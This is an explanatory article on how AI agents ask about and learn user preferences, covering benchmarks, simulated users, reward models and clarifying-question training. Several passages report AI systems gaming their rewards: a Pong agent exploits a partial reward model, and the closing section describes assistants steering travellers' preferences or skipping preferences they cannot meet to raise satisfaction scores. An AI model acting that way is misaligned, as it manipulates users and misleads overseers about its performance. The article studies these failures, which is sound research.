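| Instructions | Completed the task | Followed the rules | Success | Estimated success with replies |
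|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Ambiguous instructions lowered success rates less, to 25.0 per cent when the goal was ambiguous, 27.8 per cent when the context was and 33.7 per cent when the constraints were.

The estimates are probably optimistic because they assume that one reply supplies all the missing information and that the agent then does as well as if it had known everything from the start. In Pu and colleagues' tests, agents received replies but usually did not do that well.

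Agents often stop when they are missing a goal, but not when they are missing a rule. Suppose a traveller forgets to mention that her employer must approve any fare over $500. The assistant can book a $600 flight without any sign that it should have asked first. Huang and colleagues found that agents rarely asked when constraints were unclear, so replies could help very little. The score of zero is harsh because agents were judged on rules that nobody had told them. However, some of those rules protect credentials and private information, and a careful agent might have asked before using either.

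How often an agent asks also depends on its harness, so a poor result isn't always due to the model. Averaged over the models, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 per cent of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three harnesses.

### Asking too little and asking too much

The newest models in *ACCORD*, CoShop and LHAW are GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the scores on these tests may not hold for current systems. *iPrefBench* tests more recent models on 130 tasks in a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The user is a fictional person, Jordan Avery, with a history of 3,051 events such as purchases, messages and restaurant bookings. The agent can read the whole history and question a simulated Jordan.

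The designers classified every missing detail by where the agent should find it. If Jordan asks to book "my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the history shows which restaurant, but only Jordan knows the time and the number of people. The test can therefore count both the necessary questions the agent failed to ask and the unnecessary ones it asked.

Claude Opus 5 did best. It carried out 91.6 per cent of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but got every detail right in only 47.7 per cent of the tasks. It asked for 44.2 per cent of the details that only Jordan could supply. The other six models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen 3.8) asked for between 10.6 and 25.7 per cent. Even so, between 23 and 40 per cent of the models' requests were unnecessary.

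Some agents recognized that a detail was missing and guessed, while others didn't notice that there was a decision to make. One agent booked a round trip on the dates the app had filled in, without considering them. Agents were more alert to visible obstacles. When Jordan's preferred option was unavailable, they asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual, although only 13 tasks tested this.

The researchers then added a phase in which the agent had to look for gaps and ask about them before starting.

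| | Claude Sonnet 5, before | Claude Sonnet 5, after | Qwen 3.8-27B, before | Qwen 3.8-27B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully correct | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Necessary details requested | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Requests that were necessary | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |

Claude Sonnet 5 made about 0.7 unnecessary requests for every necessary one before the change and about 1.4 afterwards. The extra requests may be acceptable for a task like booking flights, where a wrong date is expensive. For a regular takeaway order, many people would rather get the wrong dish occasionally than answer several questions each time.

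On the phone, Claude Sonnet 5 failed to ask for about three quarters of the details it needed from Jordan. This seems odd given its results on the ask, relax or act problems of Li and colleagues, where most of its errors were unnecessary interventions. On the 2,160 problems that did need a question or a change to the constraints, it chose the wrong response only 83 times, or about 4 per cent.

The difference probably comes from how the tests present the decision. Li and colleagues' problems are short and list asking as one of the choices. The phone agent has to recognize, while operating apps, that it might need to ask a question. The extra phase in *iPrefBench* makes the phone tasks more like the short problems, and Claude's errors shift from missed questions towards unnecessary ones. An assistant therefore needs to notice that something is missing and then judge whether it matters, and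 a prompt can improve the noticing without improving the judgement.

Li and colleagues test whether a model can judge when to intervene with a question or proposal. They use pairs of similar problems, only one of which needs an intervention, so a model that always intervened would get just one problem right in each pair. GPT-6 Astra got both right in 85.6 per cent of pairs. In a follow-up with 540 problems that needed an intervention, it completed 99.1 per cent after receiving a reply.

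Formatting rules can distort such results by causing failures that show little about whether a model understood what to ask. In the main test, Astra recognized all 720 cases that called for a change to the constraints, but none of its answers passed the full check because every one left out a field that the checker required but the instructions hadn't clearly described. In the follow-up, the checker rejected 501 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 540 first answers because Gemini had wrapped them in formatting marks.

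### How well simulated users stand in for people

In *Lost in simulation* (2026), Seshadri and colleagues argue that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human users in tests of agents. *ACCORD* cites the paper in warning that real users are noisier than its simulated ones, and that higher scores may not mean more satisfied people. The benchmarks' own checks give several reasons for caution, which also matter to developers who train agents on simulated users.

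A simulated user doesn't always follow its script. In *ACCORD*, GPT-5.1 played the user and was supposed to reveal a preference whenever the agent mentioned the detail that triggered it. It did so 78 per cent of the time in shopping and 75 per cent in travel. In travel, it also failed to object to 22 per cent of the options that contradicted something it had already said. An agent could therefore do everything right and still lose points, although this is too rare to explain scores as low as 0.09 to 0.30.

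The simulated Jordan was more reliable. Researchers checked 89 of its replies by hand and found that 86 were accurate and limited to what the agent had asked. Two of the three faulty replies came in tasks where the agent did not need to ask anything, so the script had no answer and the simulator improvised.

Some of the low scores in CoShop may also reflect errors by another language model, which has to work out which features each of the agent's questions is about. This model identified the features correctly for only 74 per cent of questions, compared with 94 per cent for items. If it misreads a question about fabric, the simulated user may never form the preference the agent was asking about. Saracay and colleagues tried making agents name the features, but the agents often invented feature names and did much worse.

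Fixed rules about what users can answer may matter more. CoShop sorts features by comparing each person's purchases with the catalogue. As a result, all 100 simulated readers need an explanation before they can have a preference about a book's author, and all 100 clothes shoppers need to see examples before they can say whether they want something waterproof. Most people could answer both questions immediately. Similarly, if an *ACCORD* agent asked a real shopper about size, the shopper might say "about twenty servings" instead of deflecting. Such rules make direct questions look less useful than they would be with people.

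Other features of simulated users make the agent's job easier. They don't get bored, and they normally answer every question their script covers, whereas some people in the experiment by Zou and colleagues gave wrong answers or grew tired of answering. *ACCORD* doesn't measure frustration, and LHAW counts questions without accounting for the user's time. Since some differences between simulated users and people favour the agent and others count against it, we can't predict how it would do with people by adjusting its score by a few points.

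Comparing agents that face the same simulated user is safer than relying on the percentages themselves, but the judge is sometimes one of the agents under test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the purchases in *ACCORD*'s shopping tasks and also received the highest score. It also led in the travel tasks, where fixed rules determined the scores, but only by 0.810 to DeepSeek's 0.802 under the ordinary prompt. In *iPrefBench*, Claude Sonnet 5 was the user, the judge and one of the agents under test. People checked a sample of its judgements and agreed with 95.7 per cent.

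A more basic limit is that the designers have to write every preference before the test begins, including triggered preferences and the substitutes users will accept when an option is unavailable. The tests can therefore measure how well an agent finds a listed preference, but not how it would respond if an unforeseen option, such as a new kind of fare, led a traveller to want something that wasn't on the list.

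## How systems are trained to work from partial answers

A traveller might answer only a few dozen questions about a trip, so an assistant has to predict how they would judge the other options. Developers usually collect a small sample of judgements, fit a function to them, and use it to score the options nobody has judged. More recently, they have also trained language models to ask for missing information.

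### Scoring the rest from a sample

In reward learning from comparisons, a person says which of two options is better, for a sample of pairs. The fitted function, called a reward model, gives each option a score r. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these scores into predictions about choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

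The chance that the traveller prefers hotel A to hotel B depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 0.88 if A scores 2 points more than B, and 0.5 if the scores are equal.

During training, a program adjusts the function to make the person's choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability the function gave that choice. If A scores 2 points higher than B, the penalty is 0.13 when the traveller picks A and 2.13 when they pick B. A surprising answer therefore shifts the scores without permanently ruling out any option.

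*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train neural networks that learn by trial and error. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They said which clip was better, that the two were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. Meanwhile, the agent practised to increase the reward predicted by the reward model, which was updated as new comparisons arrived.

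The researchers also assumed that 10 per cent of answers were random. No choice could then have a predicted probability below 5 per cent, which limited the damage from a careless answer when one option was clearly better.

In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so 700 took less than an hour. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. Some agents matched or beat those trained on the true score, but the one trained on human feedback in Qbert never got past the first level. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, without anyone writing a scoring rule for a backflip.

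These experiments show that people can communicate a goal that is hard to write down by making a small sample of comparisons. The contractors judged most clips against a short description of the task, so the results don't show that such a sample can capture one person's tastes. Each robotics result with human feedback also came from a single training run.

### Options unlike the sample

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score, which led to extremely long volleys. The reward model had learned only part of what mattered from the early clips, and the agent learned to maximize that part.

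A travel assistant could make the same kind of mistake. If a traveller compares twenty hotels in pairs, all costing between $80 and $200, and always picks the more expensive one because it looks cleaner, a function that rewards high prices would fit every answer. It would rate a $900 suite above everything in the sample, and none of the traveller's answers would contradict that rating.

Searching for the highest score makes such errors more harmful. If the traveller would like 1,000 hotels equally, and the function's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring hotel is overrated by about 3.2 points on average. With a million hotels, the figure is about 4.9. The function is just as accurate on a typical hotel, but a larger catalogue is more likely to contain a large error.

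One remedy is to ask about options where the function is least reliable. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This makes sense because models with similar predictions for familiar options may differ on unfamiliar ones. But in some tasks it worked less well than choosing pairs at random. The researchers suggested that choosing pairs by the value of the information they would provide would be better, but left that to future work.

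### Robots that watch first and then ask

A person can also show a robot what to do. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) combines demonstrations with comparisons that the robot chooses. It assumes that the person's reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as the distance from an obstacle and the height of the robot's arm. The robot has to estimate the weights w.

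After a demonstration with feature totals Φ, the robot updates its beliefs using

P(w | demonstration) ∝ exp(β w · Φ) × P(w)

where β says how reliable the demonstration is. A small β allows for someone who knows what they want but is bad at steering a robot arm. A demonstration gives rough information about all the weights at once, whereas a comparison between two movements gives at most one bit but can target a particular uncertainty.

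In simulations, one demonstration and ten comparisons estimated the weights as well as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing game and 20 in a reaching task. More demonstrations didn't always help. In the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three worked worse than one.

The robot also has to choose questions that people can answer. In an earlier method, the robot chose questions whose answers it couldn't predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, by this standard, a choice between two identical movements is among the best possible questions. The robot can't predict the answer, but only because the person has no reason to prefer either movement.

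Their alternative chooses questions by information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's. Suppose an assistant estimates that a traveller is equally likely to choose either of two hotels, so its uncertainty is one bit. If the hotels are practically the same, the traveller's uncertainty is also one bit, and the question provides no information. If one hotel is on the beach and the other is beside the station, the traveller might be 95 per cent certain to pick their favourite. Their uncertainty is then about 0.29 bits, so the question provides 0.71 bits. In studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot, participants found questions chosen this way significantly easier.

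Another 15 people trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block. They used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and one that learned from a single demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants preferred the combined system and thought that its robot did the task better. But they didn't find it significantly easier to use, perhaps because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, which adds up to 11 minutes of waiting. (This study used the older way of choosing questions.)

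Some of the robots trained only on demonstrations didn't reach for the goal because they had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block. When the block was closer to the robot than it had been in training, staying away from it scored better than completing the task. As in Pong, a function that seemed adequate for the sample failed in a new situation.

Bıyık and colleagues recommend collecting demonstrations before asking questions, because the robot can then aim its questions at what the demonstrations left unclear. Their rule is to stop asking when no available question provides enough information to justify the person's effort, which the designer has to express in bits. Because the rule measures information gain, it can justify a question about leather seats even if the answer wouldn't affect the booking.

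### Treating the goal as unknown while acting

The robots above learn a reward function and then use it, whereas a system in an assistance game learns what the person wants while already acting for them. Hadfield-Menell and others introduced an early version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in 2016. Christiano and colleagues describe it as a game in which a human and a robot both try to maximize the human's reward function. They present their own method as a special case where the human's only move is to state preferences.

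In the full game, anything the person does can be evidence of what they want. A traveller might read the cancellation terms before looking at the price. If travellers who want a refundable fare do this twice as often as those who want the cheapest, an assistant that started with a 60 per cent probability of "refundable" should raise it to 75 per cent after seeing it. The traveller can also help deliberately, for example by rejecting a cheap non-refundable fare early to show that price isn't their only concern.

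The system can also wait instead of asking or booking immediately. In the earlier fare example, booking the refundable fare immediately was worth 7.6 points, and knowing the traveller's preference first raised this to 9.2. If the assistant can reserve both fares overnight for a deduction of 0.3 points, and the traveller will know by morning which they want, waiting is worth 8.9. An assistant that treated its best guess as the traveller's goal would have no reason to reserve both fares.

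This approach needs an accurate model of how people behave. If the traveller opened the cancellation terms by accident, the assistant would draw the wrong conclusion. Like the interview methods described earlier, the approach can also overlook goals that aren't on its list and has difficulty planning several steps ahead.

### Why judging one reply at a time encourages guessing

Developers also use comparisons to train language models. Typically, a judge sees a request and two possible replies and picks the better one. This can put clarifying questions at a disadvantage, because the judge sees that a question delays the answer but doesn't see the better answer it might lead to.

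Suppose a traveller whose company has two offices asks for "a hotel near the office". A correct booking scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Asking which office the traveller means scores 0.3 if the conversation ends there, because the question is polite but doesn't get the traveller a hotel. If the conversation continues for another turn, the traveller can correct a wrong booking, which raises its score to 0.5. Asking first leads to the right hotel and scores 0.9, because we subtract 0.1 for the effort of answering.

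| What the assistant does | Judged immediately | Judged one turn later |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses, with a 60% chance of being right | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Guesses, with a 95% chance of being right | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| Asks which office | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Guessing is rated higher than asking when responses are judged immediately, whether the assistant is 60 or 95 per cent sure. When responses are judged a turn later, asking is rated higher at 60 per cent and guessing at 95 per cent. With these numbers, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 80 per cent sure.

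Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, trained models on "double-turn preferences", which take the next turn of the conversation into account. On question-answering tasks, these models did better than models trained on judgements of single replies. The method could also teach a model to decide when it needed to ask a question. The researchers used simulated users to evaluate the conversations, so the results depend on how closely those users resemble people.

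Looking one turn ahead can still undervalue some questions. In the earlier example of two indirect questions about fares, neither answer was worth anything alone, but together they were worth more than the effort of giving them. A judge would have to see the result of both questions to reward the first. Developers can simulate longer conversations, but this takes more computation and gives any unrealistic behaviour by the simulated user more turns to affect the result.

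### Learning to recover a missing profile

Training a model to ask questions requires examples of good ones, which developers can produce by starting with the answers. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues began with written profiles of people's tastes in films. They had a language model, Gemini 2.0, turn each profile into a list and write a question about each item. They then removed the answers one by one, from most specific to most general, until the profile was empty.

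Each removal provides a training example. If a profile records that someone likes action films, silly humour and Steven Spielberg, the program might first remove Spielberg. The model is then given a profile with only the genre and the humour, and learns to ask about directors. From an empty profile, it learns to ask about genre. Working through the removals in reverse teaches it to ask broad questions before narrow ones.

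The researchers trained a version of Gemma, a smaller model, and let it ask a simulated user up to ten questions. They compared the profile it recovered with the original using ROUGE and BLEU, which measure how much the wording overlaps. Training raised the ROUGE score from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49.

This is strong evidence that the model learned to recover profiles of this kind, but weaker evidence that it would help someone choose a film. A language model wrote the profiles from people's film ratings, and the simulated user was trained on the same generated questions as the model asking them. Recovering any part of the profile also raises the score, whether or not that part affects what the person should watch tonight. In that respect, the method resembles a short version of exhaustive enumeration. Because every training question comes from something in a profile, the model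 gets no practice finding kinds of preferences that the profiles leave out.

### Household agents that learn when to ask

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that have to ask questions while making breakfast in a simulated home described in text. It has eight breakfast tasks and 16 simulated people, each with about 14 preferences, such as having oat milk in coffee or pouring the cereal before the milk. On average, between five and six of these preferences apply to any one task. The agent's score is the percentage of applicable preferences it satisfies.

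Patel and colleagues train a student model with help from a teacher model that can see the person's preferences. The student attempts a task, and at each step the researchers check what the teacher would have done. If the teacher adds almonds to the cereal, a student that copied it would learn to give almonds to everyone. Instead, the student has to write a question that could have revealed the preference, such as "Do you want any toppings on your cereal?"

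The researchers keep the question as a training example if it makes the student enough more likely to predict the teacher's action. Otherwise, they use the teacher's action if the student already assigns it a reasonable probability, and discard the step if not. They then train the student to favour the chosen question or action over what it originally did. They call the method Reflection-DPO because it combines reflection on what to ask with a training algorithm called direct preference optimization.

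The table shows results with simulated people who did not appear in training. All the agents used the same version of Llama 3.1.

| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the teacher's actions, with no reflection | 16.5% | 0.9 |
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Trained on its own most successful attempts | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| Untrained | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Untrained, but writes out its reasoning (ReAct) | 36.8% | 2.4 |
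| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher, which sees the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The researchers used STaR-GATE, a method by Andukuri and colleagues that teaches a model to ask questions by rewarding question sequences that led to good results, to train the agent on its own most successful attempts. They kept the top third of attempts, ranked by how many preferences each satisfied. The trained agent did no better than the untrained one, probably because even the best attempts contained few questions. STaR-GATE was designed for tasks where the model asks its questions and then acts once, so this result doesn't show that it fails on those tasks.

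Copying the teacher's actions did worse than never asking questions. The teacher never needs to ask, so its actions can't show the student how to find out what it doesn't know. A developer who trains a travel assistant on human agents' bookings could have the same problem if the records leave out the phone calls in which the agents learned what their clients wanted.

The agent trained with Reflection-DPO satisfied a share of preferences 8.6 percentage points higher than the untrained agent did, and it asked roughly seven more questions per task. With between five and six applicable preferences per breakfast, the gain is about half a preference each time. The training didn't penalize questions, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the agent asks more than it needs to.

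It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better questions and how much from asking more of them. If scores rose in a straight line from the untrained agent to the one that asks before every action, an agent asking 9.5 questions, as Reflection-DPO does, would score about 40 per cent. Reflection-DPO scores only about 3 points more than that. If early questions helped more than later ones, as they often do, an untrained agent asking the same number would score higher than this estimate. Patel and colleagues give examples in which the trained agent asked more useful questions, and say that the agent that always asked wasted some on things it could check itself, such as the heat of the stove. A fairer test would give an untrained agent a budget of nine or ten questions.

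Even the teacher violated about a third of the preferences it had access to. Sometimes it took out the butter and toasted the bread but didn't butter it, a kind of mistake that better questions can't fix.

### Keeping preferences as written rules

An assistant that works for someone repeatedly shouldn't have to ask the same questions each time. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) convert the conversation into a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold" and "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch". An assistant that kept a transcript instead would have to work out what the transcript implies before each decision.

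The CLIPR system starts with example requests and the possible responses to each, but not which responses the person would prefer. A language model looks for differences between the responses that the conversation hasn't yet covered, and asks about those. This helps keep the questions relevant to decisions the system will have to make. For example, if every drink in the examples were cold, there would be no reason to ask about temperature.

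In a study of kitchen decisions, thirty people aged 18 to 30 tried CLIPR and two alternatives: GATE, a dialogue method by Li, Tamkin and colleagues that keeps the transcript, and CIPHER, which learns from users' corrections.

| Method | Accuracy on 14 familiar kinds of decision | Accuracy on 41 new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 84.0% | 87.3% |
| GATE | 69.5% | 85.3% |
| CIPHER | 61.4% | 80.5% |

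CLIPR significantly outperformed both alternatives on familiar decisions, but only CIPHER on new ones. All three methods scored higher on the new decisions, so those evidently weren't harder. Participants also reported less effort and frustration with CLIPR, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules represented their preferences. People can read and correct a rule much more easily than the weights of a neural network.

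In tests with simulated preferences, many rules learned by one language model also worked well with others, and some worked better than the rules those models had learned themselves. But the results varied by task and by pair of models, so a traveller who switched assistants would still need to check how the new one interpreted "a quiet hotel".

CLIPR asks for more information when its accuracy drops unusually far below its past average. It accepts a revised rule only if that rule does at least as well as the current one on the decisions CLIPR has judged since the last change. In tests where a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, this check rejected 25 of 33 proposed revisions.

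The same check could block a real change of mind. Suppose a traveller has approved 40 hotels in city centres and then starts wanting quiet ones outside town. After the traveller rejects five bookings, the old rule is right in 40 of 45 cases and the new one in only five, so CLIPR would keep the old rule. Hyk and Saisubramanian say their method assumes stable preferences and targets mistakes in learning them. Their study used a fixed preference profile for all three methods, so it couldn't test how well CLIPR handles change.

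Giving more weight to recent decisions would let the rules change sooner, but would also let a few unusual trips distort them. Recording the circumstances of each choice could help to distinguish a lasting change in preference from a temporary exception. If the traveller chose all five quiet hotels after long delays, the assistant should add a rule about delays and keep the rule about city centres.

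In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) proposes a way to ask about preferences that depend on the situation. A driver might want to go fast on an empty road but be cautious in traffic, and a method that learns a single set of weights would treat the difference as noise. Bıyık's method shows a person a situation, asks them to compare two ways of continuing, and continues from the one they choose. With simulated drivers, it recovered two sets of weights and the pattern of switching between them, but with real participants it didn't find significantly different sets of weights for individual people. The extra questions needed to learn how preferences change may therefore be unnecessary for someone whose preferences hardly change.

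### The price of asking for less

Learning about features instead of whole options greatly reduces the number of questions, but designers then have to choose the features. Bıyık and colleagues gave their robots three or four features for each of the tasks where they needed between 20 and 35 comparisons without a demonstration. Christiano and colleagues' networks had to find the useful patterns themselves, and needed hundreds or thousands. (The tasks differ, so this is only a rough comparison.)

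A travel assistant could start with a fixed list of features and ask the traveller whenever an option has a property that isn't on the list. It would then ask about the first flight to allow phone calls, but it would also ask pointless questions about new seat colours unless it could judge which properties people might care about.

Asking questions as the system acts avoids failures like the endless Pong volleys, but the person has to remain available. Christiano and colleagues reduced the burden by asking less often as training went on. By the time the agent had taken twice as many steps, people were answering questions about half as often. A travel assistant could ask more on the first few trips, but it should save some questions for unfamiliar situations. A traveller who has booked ten business trips with it may never have told it anything about travelling with a baby.

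Showing people options can reveal preferences that questions miss. Fuller descriptions of items revealed such preferences in Saracay and colleagues' simulated shoppers. But examples take longer to read than a short question, and the choice of examples can influence what people want. A system could show several clearly different hotels before narrowing the search, although the traveller will never book some of them.

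Asking a person to confirm an action makes most sense when the action is hard to undo. None of the training experiments above tested this, but it follows from the expected benefit of asking, which is p × d × L, where p is the probability that the action is wrong, d is the probability that the person notices the error when asked, and L is the cost of the mistake. If there is a 5 per cent chance of booking the wrong $400 non-refundable ticket and a 50 per cent chance that the traveller notices, asking saves $10 on average. If the ticket is refundable for a $10 fee, asking saves only 25 cents.

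Frequent requests for confirmation could make each one less useful. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. If travellers noticed wrong tickets at the same rates, the benefit of confirming the $400 ticket would fall from $3.40 to $1. An assistant should save confirmations for costly mistakes and put the details most likely to be wrong, such as the date and refund terms, where the traveller will see them.

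### When satisfaction is the reward

Training a system to satisfy people can give it an incentive to change what they want. Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in formal models, and a system that asks questions has many opportunities to influence people's preferences. A traveller may have no settled preference between a small guesthouse and a large chain hotel. If good guesthouses are scarce, a travel assistant might receive an average rating of 6 from travellers who come to prefer guesthouses and 9 from those who come to prefer chains. Training on these ratings would favour questions that steer travellers towards chains, such as "Would you like the reliability of a well-known hotel?", even if nobody intended this.

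The assistant could also raise its score by not asking about preferences it can't meet. Suppose a traveller cares about five things, and the assistant can provide only three. If it asks about all five, it satisfies 60 per cent of the preferences it has heard, but if it asks only about the three it can provide, it satisfies 100 per cent. The traveller gets the same trip either way, but in the second case the assistant scores higher and the traveller never gets a chance to say that the other two things matter enough to cancel.

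*ADAPT* largely avoids both problems. Patel and colleagues wrote each simulated person's preferences in advance, and they check the agent's work against every preference that applies, whether or not the agent asked about it, so the agent gains nothing by persuading someone to want plain cereal. Because the preferences are fixed, the benchmark also can't measure how an agent would influence people whose preferences are still forming.

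Developers could apply a similar check to real travellers by recording their preferences before the conversation and scoring the assistant against that record. This would discourage manipulation but also penalize an assistant that helped someone discover they wanted one ticket instead of two. Developers could also ask for ratings after the trip, when the traveller knows what the hotel was like. But someone who enjoyed the chain hotel might still have preferred the guesthouse, and they can't report that if the assistant never showed it to them.
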